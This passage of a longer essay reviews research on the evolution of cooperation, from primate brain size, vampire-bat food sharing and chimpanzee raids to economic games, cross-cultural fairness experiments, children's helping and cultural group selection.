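Later studies have not settled whether diet or sociality better explains brain size in primates. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that the answer depends on the measure of brain size. Sociality correlates with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, and diet with brain size relative to the body. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) used a method that allows for species still adapting to a recent change in their way of life. In its sample of 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not. Species with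 more complex mating systems generally had larger brains, but a doubling of group size was associated with brains 2.7% smaller. Grabowski and colleagues also suspect that eating leaves shrank brains, rather than that eating fruit enlarged them, perhaps because a large gut uses so much energy.

All these studies look for correlations, and group size and brain size could be correlated because bigger brains let animals live in bigger groups. Testing the animals is more direct. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, gave a social task and a nonsocial task to 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on the social task but not on the nonsocial one. Group life may therefore improve social skills without raising general intelligence.

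González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to get at causes with a model. Each female in it divides her energy between brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain lets her learn skills, which she uses to obtain more energy by meeting four kinds of challenge. They tried every mix of challenges and looked for the one that produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies:

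| Challenge | Share in the best-fitting mix |
|---|---|
| Alone against nature | about 60% |
| With a partner against nature | about 30% |
| With a partner against another pair | about 10% |
| Alone against another individual | about 0% |

These are shares of the challenges that individuals face, so they don't mean that cooperation produced 30% of our brain. In this model cooperation made brains smaller, because a female could rely on her partner's skills instead of acquiring her own. Naked mole-rats fit the pattern, since they are the most cooperative mole-rats and have the smallest brains for their size. Frequent competition could also stop brains from growing, because large-brained rivals made energy so hard to obtain that females did better to reproduce early than to put energy into a brain.

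The model counts only skills that bring in energy and leaves out any benefit of social skill in finding mates or keeping a reputation. González-Forero and Gardner call the model an illustrative starting point. Social life may still have played a part, because human-sized brains evolved in the model only if young individuals kept benefiting from further learning, and González-Forero and Gardner suggest that learning from others made this possible. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, has since developed a version in which brain growth is a by-product of selection on fertility. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, point out that humans are effectively a single data point, so what enlarged brains in other primates may not have enlarged ours.

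### Intelligence without lasting bonds

Octopuses are a much clearer case, because their last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and had nothing like an octopus's brain or ours. They open jars to reach prey, and some carry coconut shells around to hide in later. *Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) calls this a puzzle for the usual theories of intelligence, because octopuses, squid and cuttlefish form no long-term bonds and typically live for less than two years. The paper suggests that the explanation is the loss of their protective shell, which began about 275 million years ago. This loss exposed the animals to predators, which kept their lives short, but also let them move into new habitats where flexible behaviour helped.

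The social behaviour they do have is often competitive. A small male cuttlefish can show courtship colours on the side of his body facing a female while imitating a female on his other side to fool a rival.

*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared brain size across 79 cephalopod species. Species on the seafloor, where food is richer and more varied than in open water, had larger brains. The estimated difference for species that live in groups was slightly negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. At least 21 of the 79 species sometimes eat their own kind.

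So intelligence can evolve without friendship, which is one premise of the pessimists' argument. It is less clear how intelligent such animals can become. Amodio and colleagues warn that simple mechanisms can produce clever-looking behaviour. And if an animal dies before it can teach its young, they have to start from nothing. In the model that Basava and colleagues tested, most conditions favour animals that learn mainly by themselves, and only a narrow set leads to the runaway accumulation of knowledge seen in humans. That accumulation requires learning from others, and so at least enough tolerance to be near them.

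### How often animals return favours

The second question is whether intelligent social animals become cooperative. Reciprocity, or helping those who have helped you, is the closest thing in nature to tit-for-tat, and vampire bats are its best-known example. A bat that gets no blood for two or three days dies, and bats that have fed sometimes regurgitate blood for those that haven't. Wilkinson's original field study, *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, found that sharing depended equally on kinship and the opportunity for repayment.

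Critics replied that the bats might be mistaking strangers for relatives, or giving in to pestering. Carter and Wilkinson (2013) tested this in *Food sharing in vampire bats*. Over two years, they withheld food from 20 captive bats, one at a time, and watched which bats fed them. Unrelated pairs made up 64% of those that shared food, compared with the 67% expected if kinship played no part. Discover's *Do Animals Share Out of the Goodness of Their Hearts?* reports that past help from the hungry bat was 8.5 times as important as kinship in predicting donations, and that fed bats tended to seek out hungry ones, which doesn't look like giving in to pestering.

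The bats also appear to be careful about whom they trust. Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020), in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, put strangers together for 15 months. Pairs groomed each other more and more, which requires giving up little, before either bat gave any blood. New food-sharing relationships were rare. Starting with small favours limits how much a cheat can take, a precaution that tit-for-tat lacks.

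Norway rats return favours too. *Reciprocity* (Schweinfurth and Call, 2019) reviews experiments in which one rat pulls a platform that brings food to another, and up to six days later they swap places. Rats give more food to partners who fed them than to partners who didn't. Females that have received help are also more willing to help a rat they have never met.

Many biologists still think well-proven cases of reciprocity are rare. *Game theory in biology*, a survey article, cites a review concluding that other explanations matter more, such as coercion or joint action that benefits each participant immediately. For example, a small bird that joins a mob to drive off an owl may only want the owl gone. Experiments don't always resolve these disputes, because most use favours that the giver loses almost nothing by doing or tasks that the animals have to be trained to do (Carter and Wilkinson,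 2013, *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*). Schweinfurth and Call reply that sceptics often expect animals to keep exact accounts, which people rarely do with their friends.

Several mechanisms could produce the same exchange of help between animals. Rats seem to decide whether to help a partner by how it treated them last time, and they form no obvious bonds even after 18 months in the same cage. Vampire bats seem to help partners they are attached to, and the attachment grows out of past help. If that is right, the bats have something like friendship, and it evolved in a small animal without great intelligence. But researchers infer the attachment from which bats groom and feed each other. A better test would be whether a bat keeps feeding a long-time partner that can never feed another bat again.

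### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees are far more intelligent than bats or rats and form alliances that last for years, but they don't seem to be correspondingly generous. In 2005 the anthropologist Joan Silk and her colleagues let chimpanzees choose between food for themselves and the same food plus a portion for a companion. The companion's presence made no difference to what they chose. In 2011, however, Victoria Horner and her colleagues used a different procedure and found that chimpanzees did prefer the generous option.

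In 2014, Judith Burkart and colleagues gave one standard test to 15 primate species, including humans. An animal could bring food within reach of its group without getting any itself. The best predictor of helping was how much a species shares infant care. Marmosets, small-brained monkeys that raise their young together, helped far more than chimpanzees did. This is also a correlation, but it suggests that a species' generosity depends more on how it raises its young than on how intelligent it is.

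Male chimpanzees patrol the borders of their territory together and sometimes kill neighbours they find alone. In 2014 Michael Wilson and colleagues compiled records from 18 chimpanzee and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees. Observers saw 58 of these, inferred 41 from evidence such as wounds on bodies, and suspected the other 53. About two-thirds were attacks on other communities, and attackers typically outnumbered victims eight to one. Killing was no more common where people had disturbed the animals more. In 2010 John Mitani and colleagues reported that a community at Ngogo in Uganda had enlarged its territory by 22% after a decade of attacks on its neighbours.

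These raids show that cooperation within a group can be closely tied to harming outsiders, since a male who patrolled alone would be in great danger. They also fit the earlier calculation about seizing a shared resource. Eight attackers face little risk from one victim, so the expected loss from fighting, which kept the peace in that example, nearly disappears. Even if two communities are evenly matched overall, a patrol has the advantage when it meets a single neighbour.

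Wilson and colleagues found one suspected killing among bonobos. Chimpanzees averaged about eight killings per community, so four chimpanzee communities observed for as long would have had about 34. Bonobo groups often meet peacefully, and in 2023 Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck described members of two groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo grooming and sharing food with each other. However, Maud Mouginot and colleagues found in 2024 that male bonobos behaved aggressively towards other males more often than male chimpanzees did.

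Chimpanzees and bonobos are closely related and have brains of similar size, so intelligence can't explain their difference in behaviour. A common explanation is that bonobos live where food is plentiful enough for females to travel together and form coalitions that restrain males. This would fit Millidge's view that balanced power favours cooperation. But the two species differ in many ways, and comparing one pair of species can't show which difference matters.

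### Cooperation through kinship

Ants and honeybees cooperate more completely than any primate, with tiny brains. A worker bee may spend her whole life raising the queen's offspring and die defending the hive. The biologist William Hamilton explained this in 1964 with a rule: selection favours helping a relative when

$$rb>c,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the relative, and $r$ is roughly the chance that the relative carries a copy of any given gene of the helper's. For the gift that costs 1 and brings 3, $r$ must be above 1/3, which is the threshold that assortment had to pass in Alger and Weibull's model. Kinship is a very reliable form of assortment.

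It doesn't remove every conflict. Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker can produce sons without mating. Her own son carries half her genes, a son of the queen carries a quarter, and a son of another worker carries, on average,

$$\frac18+\frac{1}{4n},$$

where $n$ is the number of males the queen mated with. If she mated once, this is 3/8, and workers do better to raise each other's sons than the queen's. If she mated with twelve males, it is about 0.15, so each worker gains if the others don't lay. Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed in 1989 that honeybee workers, whose queens mate many times, do eat nearly all the eggs that other workers lay. Ratnieks and Tom Wenseleers later compared ten species of bees and wasps and found that fewer workers try to lay where this policing is more effective. Much of the selflessness of a hive therefore depends on enforcement. It also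 stops at the hive entrance, and colonies of many ant species fight their neighbours to the death.

### Cells that became bodies

The strongest case of cooperation arising under competition is the body. A human body contains around 30 trillion cells, whose distant ancestors lived separately and competed. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called shifts like the one from single cells to bodies major evolutionary transitions. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* lists three features these transitions share: units that once reproduced independently can reproduce only as part of a larger whole, they divide the work between them, and new ways of storing and passing on information support the whole.

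A skin cell works for the body instead of leaving descendants in the next generation because the body's eggs or sperm carry the same genes. This cooperation is stable largely because most animals begin as one cell. Suppose 1% of the cells in a body are cheats that multiply 10% faster than the rest. After 50 rounds of growth, they make up about 54% of the body. If each new body started from a thousand of these cells, nearly every one would inherit cheats, and the cheats would keep gaining. If each starts from a single cell, some bodies consist only of cheats and do badly, while the others have none, so cheats can no longer live off cooperators.

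Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues tested this in 2011 with a social amoeba, whose cells live alone until food runs out and then gather into a stalk topped with spores. The stalk cells die. When the researchers repeatedly mixed unrelated cells, cheats evolved that could destroy the whole structure, but such cheats couldn't spread among close relatives. Unlike the comparisons of brains, this was an experiment, so it supports a claim about causes.

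Cancer is the same failure inside a body. A cell acquires mutations that let it keep dividing despite signals to stop, its descendants outgrow their neighbours, and selection favours whichever of them grow fastest, much as in the argument for growth maximizers. Bodies limit this because damaged cells destroy themselves, neighbouring cells restrain them, and the immune system kills many that escape. Elephants have far more cells that could turn cancerous than people do, but they don't get correspondingly more cancer. One likely reason is that they carry about 20 copies of a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, while people have one.

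Most cancers die with their host, so they can't improve from one body to the next. A few can, because they spread between animals. One lineage of tumour cells has passed from dog to dog during mating for thousands of years. Another spreads among Tasmanian devils when they bite each other, and has killed most of the devils in many areas.

Cooperation among cells differs from the bargaining among equals that Millidge has in mind. Cells don't need to care about anything to cooperate. They do so because they share genes and can't leave descendants separately, and because the body destroys many that defect.

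Unrelated organisms can also merge. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside another kind of cell more than a billion years ago. They now reproduce only inside their hosts, so the two share nearly all their interests. Their interests diverge in males, because children inherit mitochondria only from their mothers. Selection on mitochondria therefore does little to remove mutations that harm only males. In many plants, mitochondrial mutations that prevent a plant from making pollen have spread, because plants pass on mitochondria through seeds, not pollen.

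## Experiments with people

When one animal helps another, it is hard to rule out that the helper will get something back. Experimenters can come much closer to ruling this out with people. They have people play a game once, for real money, with an anonymous stranger, so a player who gives something up has no reason to expect it back.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before replying. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other gets nothing. A selfish second player therefore defects whatever the first one did. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, report that in slightly more complex versions of this game, 40 to 60% of second players repay cooperation with cooperation, while often about as many always defect. They call the players who repay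 cooperation strong reciprocators, meaning people who will pay to reward fair treatment and punish unfair treatment even when they can never gain from it.

This is different from wishing the other player well. Suppose the second player values each of the first player's points at $w$ of her own. She cooperates after cooperation if $5+5w>7$, and after defection if $7w>2+2w$. Both conditions require $w$ to be above 0.4, so anyone with enough goodwill to return cooperation in this game would also cooperate after a defection. Strong reciprocators cooperate only after cooperation. They care about fairness for its own sake, which is a cooperative motive, but it benefits only people who have treated them well.

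### Offers that people can refuse

Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers on the ultimatum game, where a refused offer leaves both players with nothing. On average, proposers offered 40% of the pot and responders refused 16% of offers.

A selfish proposer might offer just as much. Fehr and Henrich cite an experiment in which responders refused offers of 20% with probability 0.8, so a proposer who offered that could expect only $0.2\times 80=16\%$ of the pot. Cooper and Kagel (2009) report in their survey of these experiments, *Other Regarding Preferences*, that proposers typically earn the most by offering about 40 to 45%.

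The dictator game removes the threat of rejection, because the receiver has to take whatever the other player gives. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, compared it with the ultimatum game and concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers. The most common choice fell from an equal split in the ultimatum game to nothing in the dictator game, although more than half of the dictators still gave something. Doubling the pot did not change these results.

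Comparing the ultimatum and dictator games is a fairly direct test of even footing, because they differ only in whether the receiver can punish a mean offer by refusing it. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games found that dictators gave an average of 28.3% of the pot, and 64% gave something. Those who gave therefore averaged about 44%, close to the usual ultimatum offer. If they would have offered the same under threat of refusal, the other 36% would need to offer only about a third of the pot to raise the overall average to 40%. On that reading, the power to refuse mainly makes a selfish minority offer more. The calculation is rough because the two averages come from different experiments, and some of Engel's receivers were charities or people in obvious need.

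Responders also gain much less from the power to refuse when somebody else will accept. Urs Fischbacher, Christina Fong and Ernst Fehr had one proposer make the same offer to several responders, with chance deciding who got the money if more than one accepted. Responders' share of the pot fell from roughly 40% with one responder to 20% with two and 15% with five. With five responders, the chance that a given responder refused a 20% offer fell from 0.8 to 0.15. Those who believed all the others would refuse still refused as often as before. So people who can't count on each other to refuse may get less than a dictator would have given them.

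Larger sums change players' behavior only a little. When Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth raised the stakes in Slovakia, the average offer fell from 45 to 43%, and players refused 14% of offers below half, down from 26%. Lisa Cameron found no significant change in offers in Indonesia, where, according to Fehr and Henrich, players divided as much as three months' income.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function in 1999 that covers both games. With two players, it is

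$$U=x-\alpha\max(y-x,\,0)-\beta\max(x-y,\,0),$$

where $x$ is a player's own money, $y$ is the other player's, $\alpha$ is how much she minds being behind, and $\beta$ is how much she minds being ahead. If the pot is 1 and the proposer offers a share $s$ below one half, accepting is worth $s-\alpha(1-2s)$ to the responder, so she refuses any offer below

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}.$$

A responder with $\alpha=1$ rejects any offer below a third. A dictator who gives $s$ gets utility $1-s-\beta(1-2s)$, which rises with $s$ only if $\beta$ is above one half, so he gives half if $\beta$ is above one half and nothing if it is below.

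Many dictators give something in between, so the model is incomplete. It also ignores intentions, and Sally Blount showed in 1995 that people accept worse offers when a random device makes them. But the model separates two motives that matter for outsiders, resentment at being behind and discomfort at being ahead. Resentment protects people only if they can act on it, as responders can. A person who can't refuse depends on the other player's discomfort, which Fehr and Schmidt assume is never stronger than resentment.

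### Care, guilt and appearances

Some dictators seem to give because they want to look fair. Procedures that hide each choice even from the experimenter cut gifts by about half. In 2006 Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes offered dictators who had just divided \$10 the option to take \$9 and leave instead, in which case the receiver would never hear of the game. More than a quarter took the \$9. A selfish person would have kept the \$10, and someone who cared about the receiver would have shared it. Those who left apparently wanted to avoid disappointing someone who knew about the choice.

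The available options also affect how much people give. John List found in 2007 that about 70% of dictators gave something in the ordinary game, but only about a third did when they could also take a dollar from the other player. Engel found no significant effect of such an option. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, a reanalysis by Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann confirmed most of Engel's results but found that the option to take had a substantial effect.

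None of this rules out real care, and some experiments isolate it better. In 1981 Daniel Batson and his colleagues had 44 women watch an accomplice, posing as another student, pretend to receive electric shocks. Each woman could offer to take the remaining shocks herself. Of those who declined, some were free to leave and others had to keep watching. Someone who only wants to end her own distress will leave if she can. Among women who thought the victim was unlike them, 18% offered to take her place when leaving was easy and 64% when it wasn't. Among those who thought she was like them, 91% offered when leaving was easy and 82% when it wasn't. With only about 11 women in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern suggests that the women cared about the victim herself, much more so if she seemed similar to them.

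In a much larger study outside the laboratory, reported in 2019, Alain Cohn and his colleagues handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at reception desks in 40 countries. Staff contacted the supposed owner about 40% of the time when the wallet held no money and 51% when it held about \$13. The increase suggests that people disliked feeling like thieves. To test whether people also cared about the owner's welfare, the researchers put a key, which is valuable to its owner and useless to anyone else, in some of the wallets in three countries. The key raised the return rate by about 9 percentage points, so concern for the owner also led people to return wallets.

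### Paying to punish

A public goods game is a common-pot game like the one Hauser and colleagues studied, usually with equal players. Suppose each of four players receives 20 units, and every unit contributed pays 0.4 to each of them. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32. Someone who keeps her 20 units while the others contribute theirs ends up with 44.

Players usually start by contributing about half of what they have, and contributions then fall from round to round. In one experiment that Fehr and Henrich describe, about half of the players contributed more when others did, but most of these gave slightly less than the others' average. About 30% gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave. These proportions are enough to destroy cooperation. Suppose half of a large group gives four-fifths of the average it expects, and the rest give nothing. If the first half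 expects an average of 10 units, the actual average is 4. If it then expects each round's average to match the last, the next two averages are 1.6 and 0.64.

Some of this may be confusion rather than a motive. In 2016 Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people play with computers, which can't benefit from a contribution. The players knew this, but they still matched the computers' contributions much as they would have matched people's, and many misunderstood how to make the most money. Contributions in a single public goods game are therefore weak evidence of concern for others. But in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (2017), Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög studied more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Those who cooperated in one kind of game tended to cooperate in others and to trust strangers more, so the games seem to measure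 a lasting disposition, at least in part.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter added punishment in a 2002 experiment with 240 students in Zurich. After seeing what everyone had contributed, a player could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member of her group. In the four-player game above, the others could cancel a free-rider's gain of 12 units by spending 4 between them. But no individual player benefited from punishing, because the experimenters formed new groups every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Even so, 84% of players punished someone at least once, mostly people who had contributed less than average. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't, and by the last round without punishment most players contributed nothing.

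Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak tested whether people punish free-riders to teach them a lesson for the benefit of their next partners. They withheld results from players until the last round, so that punishment could not change anyone's behaviour during the game. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* reports that people still punished about as much as before. Anger seems a better explanation, which fits the role that Millidge gives it, but people can be angry at free-riders and still be indifferent to those who have neither helped nor harmed them.

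Punishment can also undermine cooperation. In a 2008 study by Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter, 1,120 people in 16 cities, mostly students, played a similar game in groups that stayed together for ten rounds. Players everywhere punished free-riders. In some cities, including Muscat and Athens, they also often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which the researchers called antisocial punishment. They may have been taking revenge on those they suspected of punishing them earlier. With punishment available, players in Boston contributed an average of 18 of their 20 units, while those in Athens contributed fewer than 6. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people more readily excused cheating on taxes or fares.

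This counts strongly against the idea that balanced power produces cooperation by itself. Players in all 16 cities had the same money and the same power to punish each other. The norms they brought with them seem to explain much of the difference between cities.

### Fairness across societies

Most of these players were students. To find out whether such results reflect human nature or one kind of society, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, took the games to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. People in none of these societies behaved as the purely selfish model predicts, but the societies differed much more than student groups do. Average ultimatum offers ranged from about a quarter of the pot among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who hardly ever refused a low offer, to well over half among the whale hunters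 of Lamalera in Indonesia. In parts of New Guinea, people sometimes refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

Henrich and colleagues found that offers were higher in societies with more trade and in those where people gain more from working together, as in hunting whales, which nobody can catch alone. Individual differences in wealth, age or sex explained little. The results suggest that the capacity to care about fairness is widely shared, but that what counts as fair and how much people will give up for it depend on the society they grew up in.

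*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich 2010) reports a second round of experiments, with 2,148 people, that measured these influences more carefully. Players divided a day's local wage. The researchers measured trade by the share of a community's calories that came from the market, which ranged from none among the Hadza foragers of Tanzania to all in Missouri. Each extra 20 percentage points went with offers about 2 to 3.4 percentage points higher, or between 10 and 17 points across the full range. Following Christianity or Islam went with offers 6 to 10 points higher. People in larger communities were more willing to punish unfairness, which makes sense if gossip keeps people honest in a village but reaches too few people in a larger place.

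These are correlations, and fair-minded communities may find it easier to trade. The evidence on religion depends heavily on a few places, because in 10 of the 15 populations at least 97% of the sample followed a world religion. Henrich also points out that cash and anonymity lead players to apply their local norms for dealing with people outside lasting relationships. The Hadza made low offers in these games, but they share meat widely within their camps. The games are therefore better evidence of how people treat strangers than of how kind they are at home.

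People who are generous to strangers still tend to favour their own group. Angelo Romano and colleagues had 18,411 people in 42 nations play prisoner's dilemmas and reported in 2021 that people generally cooperated more with compatriots than with foreigners. Compatriots had no more chance to repay them than foreigners did, so future reward can't explain the difference. People still gave something to foreigners, so their concern for foreigners was weaker but not absent.

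### Children who help

Young children have had less time than adults to learn which behavior benefits them. In a 2006 study by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, an adult dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, or walked into a closed cabinet with his hands full. Of 24 children aged 18 months, 22 helped in at least one such task, usually within seconds and without thanks or reward. They seldom picked up the marker when he had thrown it down on purpose, so they were responding to what he wanted. Three young chimpanzees raised by people also fetched objects that a person couldn't reach, but they did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem.

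Warneken and Tomasello later found that toddlers who received a toy for helping helped less afterwards, which is hard to explain if they had been helping for rewards. In 2012, Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello looked at motive more directly by measuring two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal. The children's pupils narrowed about equally whether they helped an adult themselves or watched someone else do it, and stayed wider when nobody helped. Apparently they wanted the adult to get help and did not need credit for it.

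Children find it harder, however, to give up something they want than to hand over a marker. In a 2008 study, Ernst Fehr, Helen Bernhard and Bettina Rockenbach let 229 Swiss children divide sweets with an absent child. When sharing left them with fewer sweets, about 9% of three- and four-year-olds shared, compared with 45% of seven- and eight-year-olds. The children were also more generous to those from their own playschool or school. In 2013, Bailey House and colleagues compared six societies and found that children begin to share more like local adults in middle childhood when sharing leaves them with less. An early readiness to help may well be part of human nature, but sacrifice for others develops later and seems to depend more on learning.

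When 37 laboratories repeated a well-known 2007 experiment, 49% of the babies chose a puppet that had helped another up a hill over one that had pushed it down, which is about what chance would produce. The original experiment had found that infants under a year old preferred the helper.

### Are people applying old habits?

Many evolutionary researchers explain generosity in anonymous games by pointing to the small groups in which our ancestors lived. People met repeatedly and heard how others had behaved, so helping others usually benefited the helper. Anonymous single meetings were rare. On this account, feelings that evolved in those groups now make people generous even in anonymous experiments, much as an evolved taste for sugar makes people eat too much of it today. Fehr and Henrich reply that if people were confusing the two situations, they would behave the same way in both, but their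 behavior differs. In public goods games with punishment, players contributed 95% of their money when groups stayed together and 60 to 70% in single meetings. In ultimatum games, 82% of responders demanded more when future proposers could see their record. When punishing and rewarding became five times as expensive, people immediately did less of both.

These results show that people notice the difference, but they don't fully explain why players still contribute more than half when they will never meet again. In another experiment, people refused to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, although they knew it was fudge. Fehr and Henrich think that \$20 would persuade most of them, and they are probably right. But the disgust would still serve no purpose, so a feeling can respond to money and still be triggered by mistake.

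Another version of the objection doesn't require players to be confused. Suppose helping someone means losing 1 point, and wrongly assuming you won't meet them again means losing 20. Helping is then the better choice whenever the chance of meeting again is above 5%. In 2011, Andrew Delton and colleagues showed in simulations that selection under this uncertainty produces agents who help even when they have good evidence that they won't meet the other agent again. Fehr and Henrich had asked 120 players whether they believed they would meet new people each round and stay anonymous, and 96% said yes, but a player can say yes and still have a 5% doubt.

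Fehr and Henrich's comparison with other primates is harder to answer. Many monkeys and apes live in small groups, meet the same unrelated companions every day and can learn who is reliable. If living this way were enough to produce misplaced generosity, they should show it too, especially in zoos, where they often live in unusually large groups, but researchers have seen nothing close to strong reciprocity in them. Something else must have happened in human evolution. It could be that our ancestors depended more on partners and talked about each other, in which case human generosity might still be misplaced.

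Both sides can accept that people have this motive, but they disagree about where it came from. If it is a misfire, people have it because they can't fully switch off feelings that helped their ancestors in lasting relationships, and a mind that could better judge its chances of meeting someone again would have less of it. If Fehr and Henrich are right that the motive was itself an advantage, the advantage must have come from something other than kinship, repayment or reputation. Henrich's later work suggests that it came from norms that helped some societies grow and spread at the expense of others.

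## The human historical record

When groups with different norms live side by side, some groups' norms can spread at the expense of others'. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* lists three ways this happens: a group with useful norms may grow faster, its neighbours may copy it, or it may defeat them. Anthropologists call this cultural group selection. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue that it made people more cooperative than genes alone could have.

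Within any group, someone who makes sacrifices for the others tends to have fewer children than someone who doesn't, even if groups with many such people do better. Let $F$ be the share of the variation in a trait that lies between groups, and let $c$ be what the trait costs its bearer. Let $B$ be how much better the average member does in a group where everyone has the trait than in one where nobody has it. The trait spreads if

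$$F\,B>(1-F)\,c.$$

$F$ is usually small for genes because people who move or marry into another group take their genes with them. But they often adopt the new group's customs, so norms and conformity make members of a group more alike in behaviour than in genes, as *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* explains. Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries in 2009 and estimated $F$ at about 0.005 for genes and 0.08 for the values people reported in surveys. At these values, the benefit to the group must be 199 times the individual's loss for a genetic trait to spread, but only 11.5 times for a cultural one.

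### Punishment can stabilise anything

Reputation helps to enforce norms, but *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* points out that tracking everyone's record gets harder as groups grow. Punishment can work in larger groups, though it can sustain any other behaviour as well as cooperation (Boyd and Richerson, 1992, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*).

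A simple example shows where "anything else" comes from. Suppose a villager loses 1 point by following a rule. If she breaks it, each of her 20 neighbours takes half a point from her, so she loses 10. Each neighbour gives up 0.2 points to punish her, but one who doesn't is punished in the same way and loses about 10 himself. Everyone therefore does best to obey and to punish. The calculation is the same whether the rule tells people to share meat, avoid a harmless fish, cut their daughters' genitals or raid the next village.

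The result depends on people punishing those who fail to punish. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, explain that when Boyd and Richerson also modelled punishers who punished only free-riders, the population settled into a mixture of punishers, cooperators who didn't punish, and free-riders. Henrich and Boyd (2001) say that one free-rider problem replaces another, since people who cooperate but never punish avoid the trouble of punishing.

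This second problem is milder than the first. Someone who contributes to a common project gives up the same amount however many others contribute, but a punisher loses points only when there is somebody to punish. At 0.2 points per offender, she loses 10 points in a group with 50 offenders and 0.2 in a group with one. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) showed in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that fairly weak competition between groups can therefore sustain punishment once defectors are rare.

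Krasnow and colleagues think punishment and cooperation can evolve without competition between groups. In their simulations, both evolved by individual selection alone, because a punished free-rider cooperates whenever the punisher is present. If a punisher gives up 1 point to punish and the offender's later contributions bring her 0.3 points in each of five rounds, she gains half a point overall. But their agents couldn't punish cooperators, so the model excludes the antisocial punishment that ruined cooperation among the players in Athens. An experiment gives their view more support. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) found that whenever the two theories made different predictions, people behaved as if they were protecting their own gains from cooperation rather than the group's norms.

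### Which norms win, and what they do to motives

If punishment can stabilise any norm, something else has to explain why so many norms are useful. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, point to wars between clans in highland New Guinea, which fairly often destroyed a clan as a group. Most of its members survived and joined other clans, so their genes survived but their clan's customs often didn't. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated in 1995 that at the rates of clan extinction recorded there, a single useful custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

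New Guinea gives little information about which customs won. The Nuer of southern Sudan are a better case. Their marriage payments tied people into larger tribes than those of the neighbouring Dinka, which helped them cooperate and raise larger forces. They used these forces to expand rapidly into Dinka land in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, absorbing many of the people they defeated.

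Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that larger and better-organised groups have displaced smaller ones throughout history, but doubts the usual explanation of how groups stay different. In experiments on social dilemmas, people seldom simply copy the majority. They more often copy whoever earns most, which tends to reduce cooperation. People also disobey their own norms. For example, the Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons but invest more in daughters, who have better marriage prospects in a poor community. Smith thinks that people often design norms to serve themselves, and that these norms benefit the group when its members' fortunes depend on its success.

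Smith also separates two versions of the theory, which imply different motives. In one, people conform to a custom of helping even though each would do better by shirking, so their help is a sacrifice. In the other, punishment makes helping the selfish choice. Boyd now favours the second version and says it does not predict "that people will be altruists".

Richerson and colleagues argue that enforced norms might still produce cooperative motives. If groups exile or execute people who can't control their aggression, and people whose poor social skills embarrass their families struggle to find mates, then those who feel shame and learn rules easily will leave more children. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* cites studies in which the brain's reward circuits respond when people comply with norms, and interprets this as a sign that compliance becomes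 a goal rather than a burden. Someone who has taken a rule about sharing to heart then shares even when nobody is watching, though people can also take rules about raiding to heart.

### Foragers who combine against bullies

In 1993 the anthropologist Christopher Boehm published a survey of 48 small societies, mostly without strong leaders, and argued that their equality was deliberate. When a man gave orders, the others mocked him, ignored him or moved away from him, and in extreme cases they exiled or killed him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because ordinary members together dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

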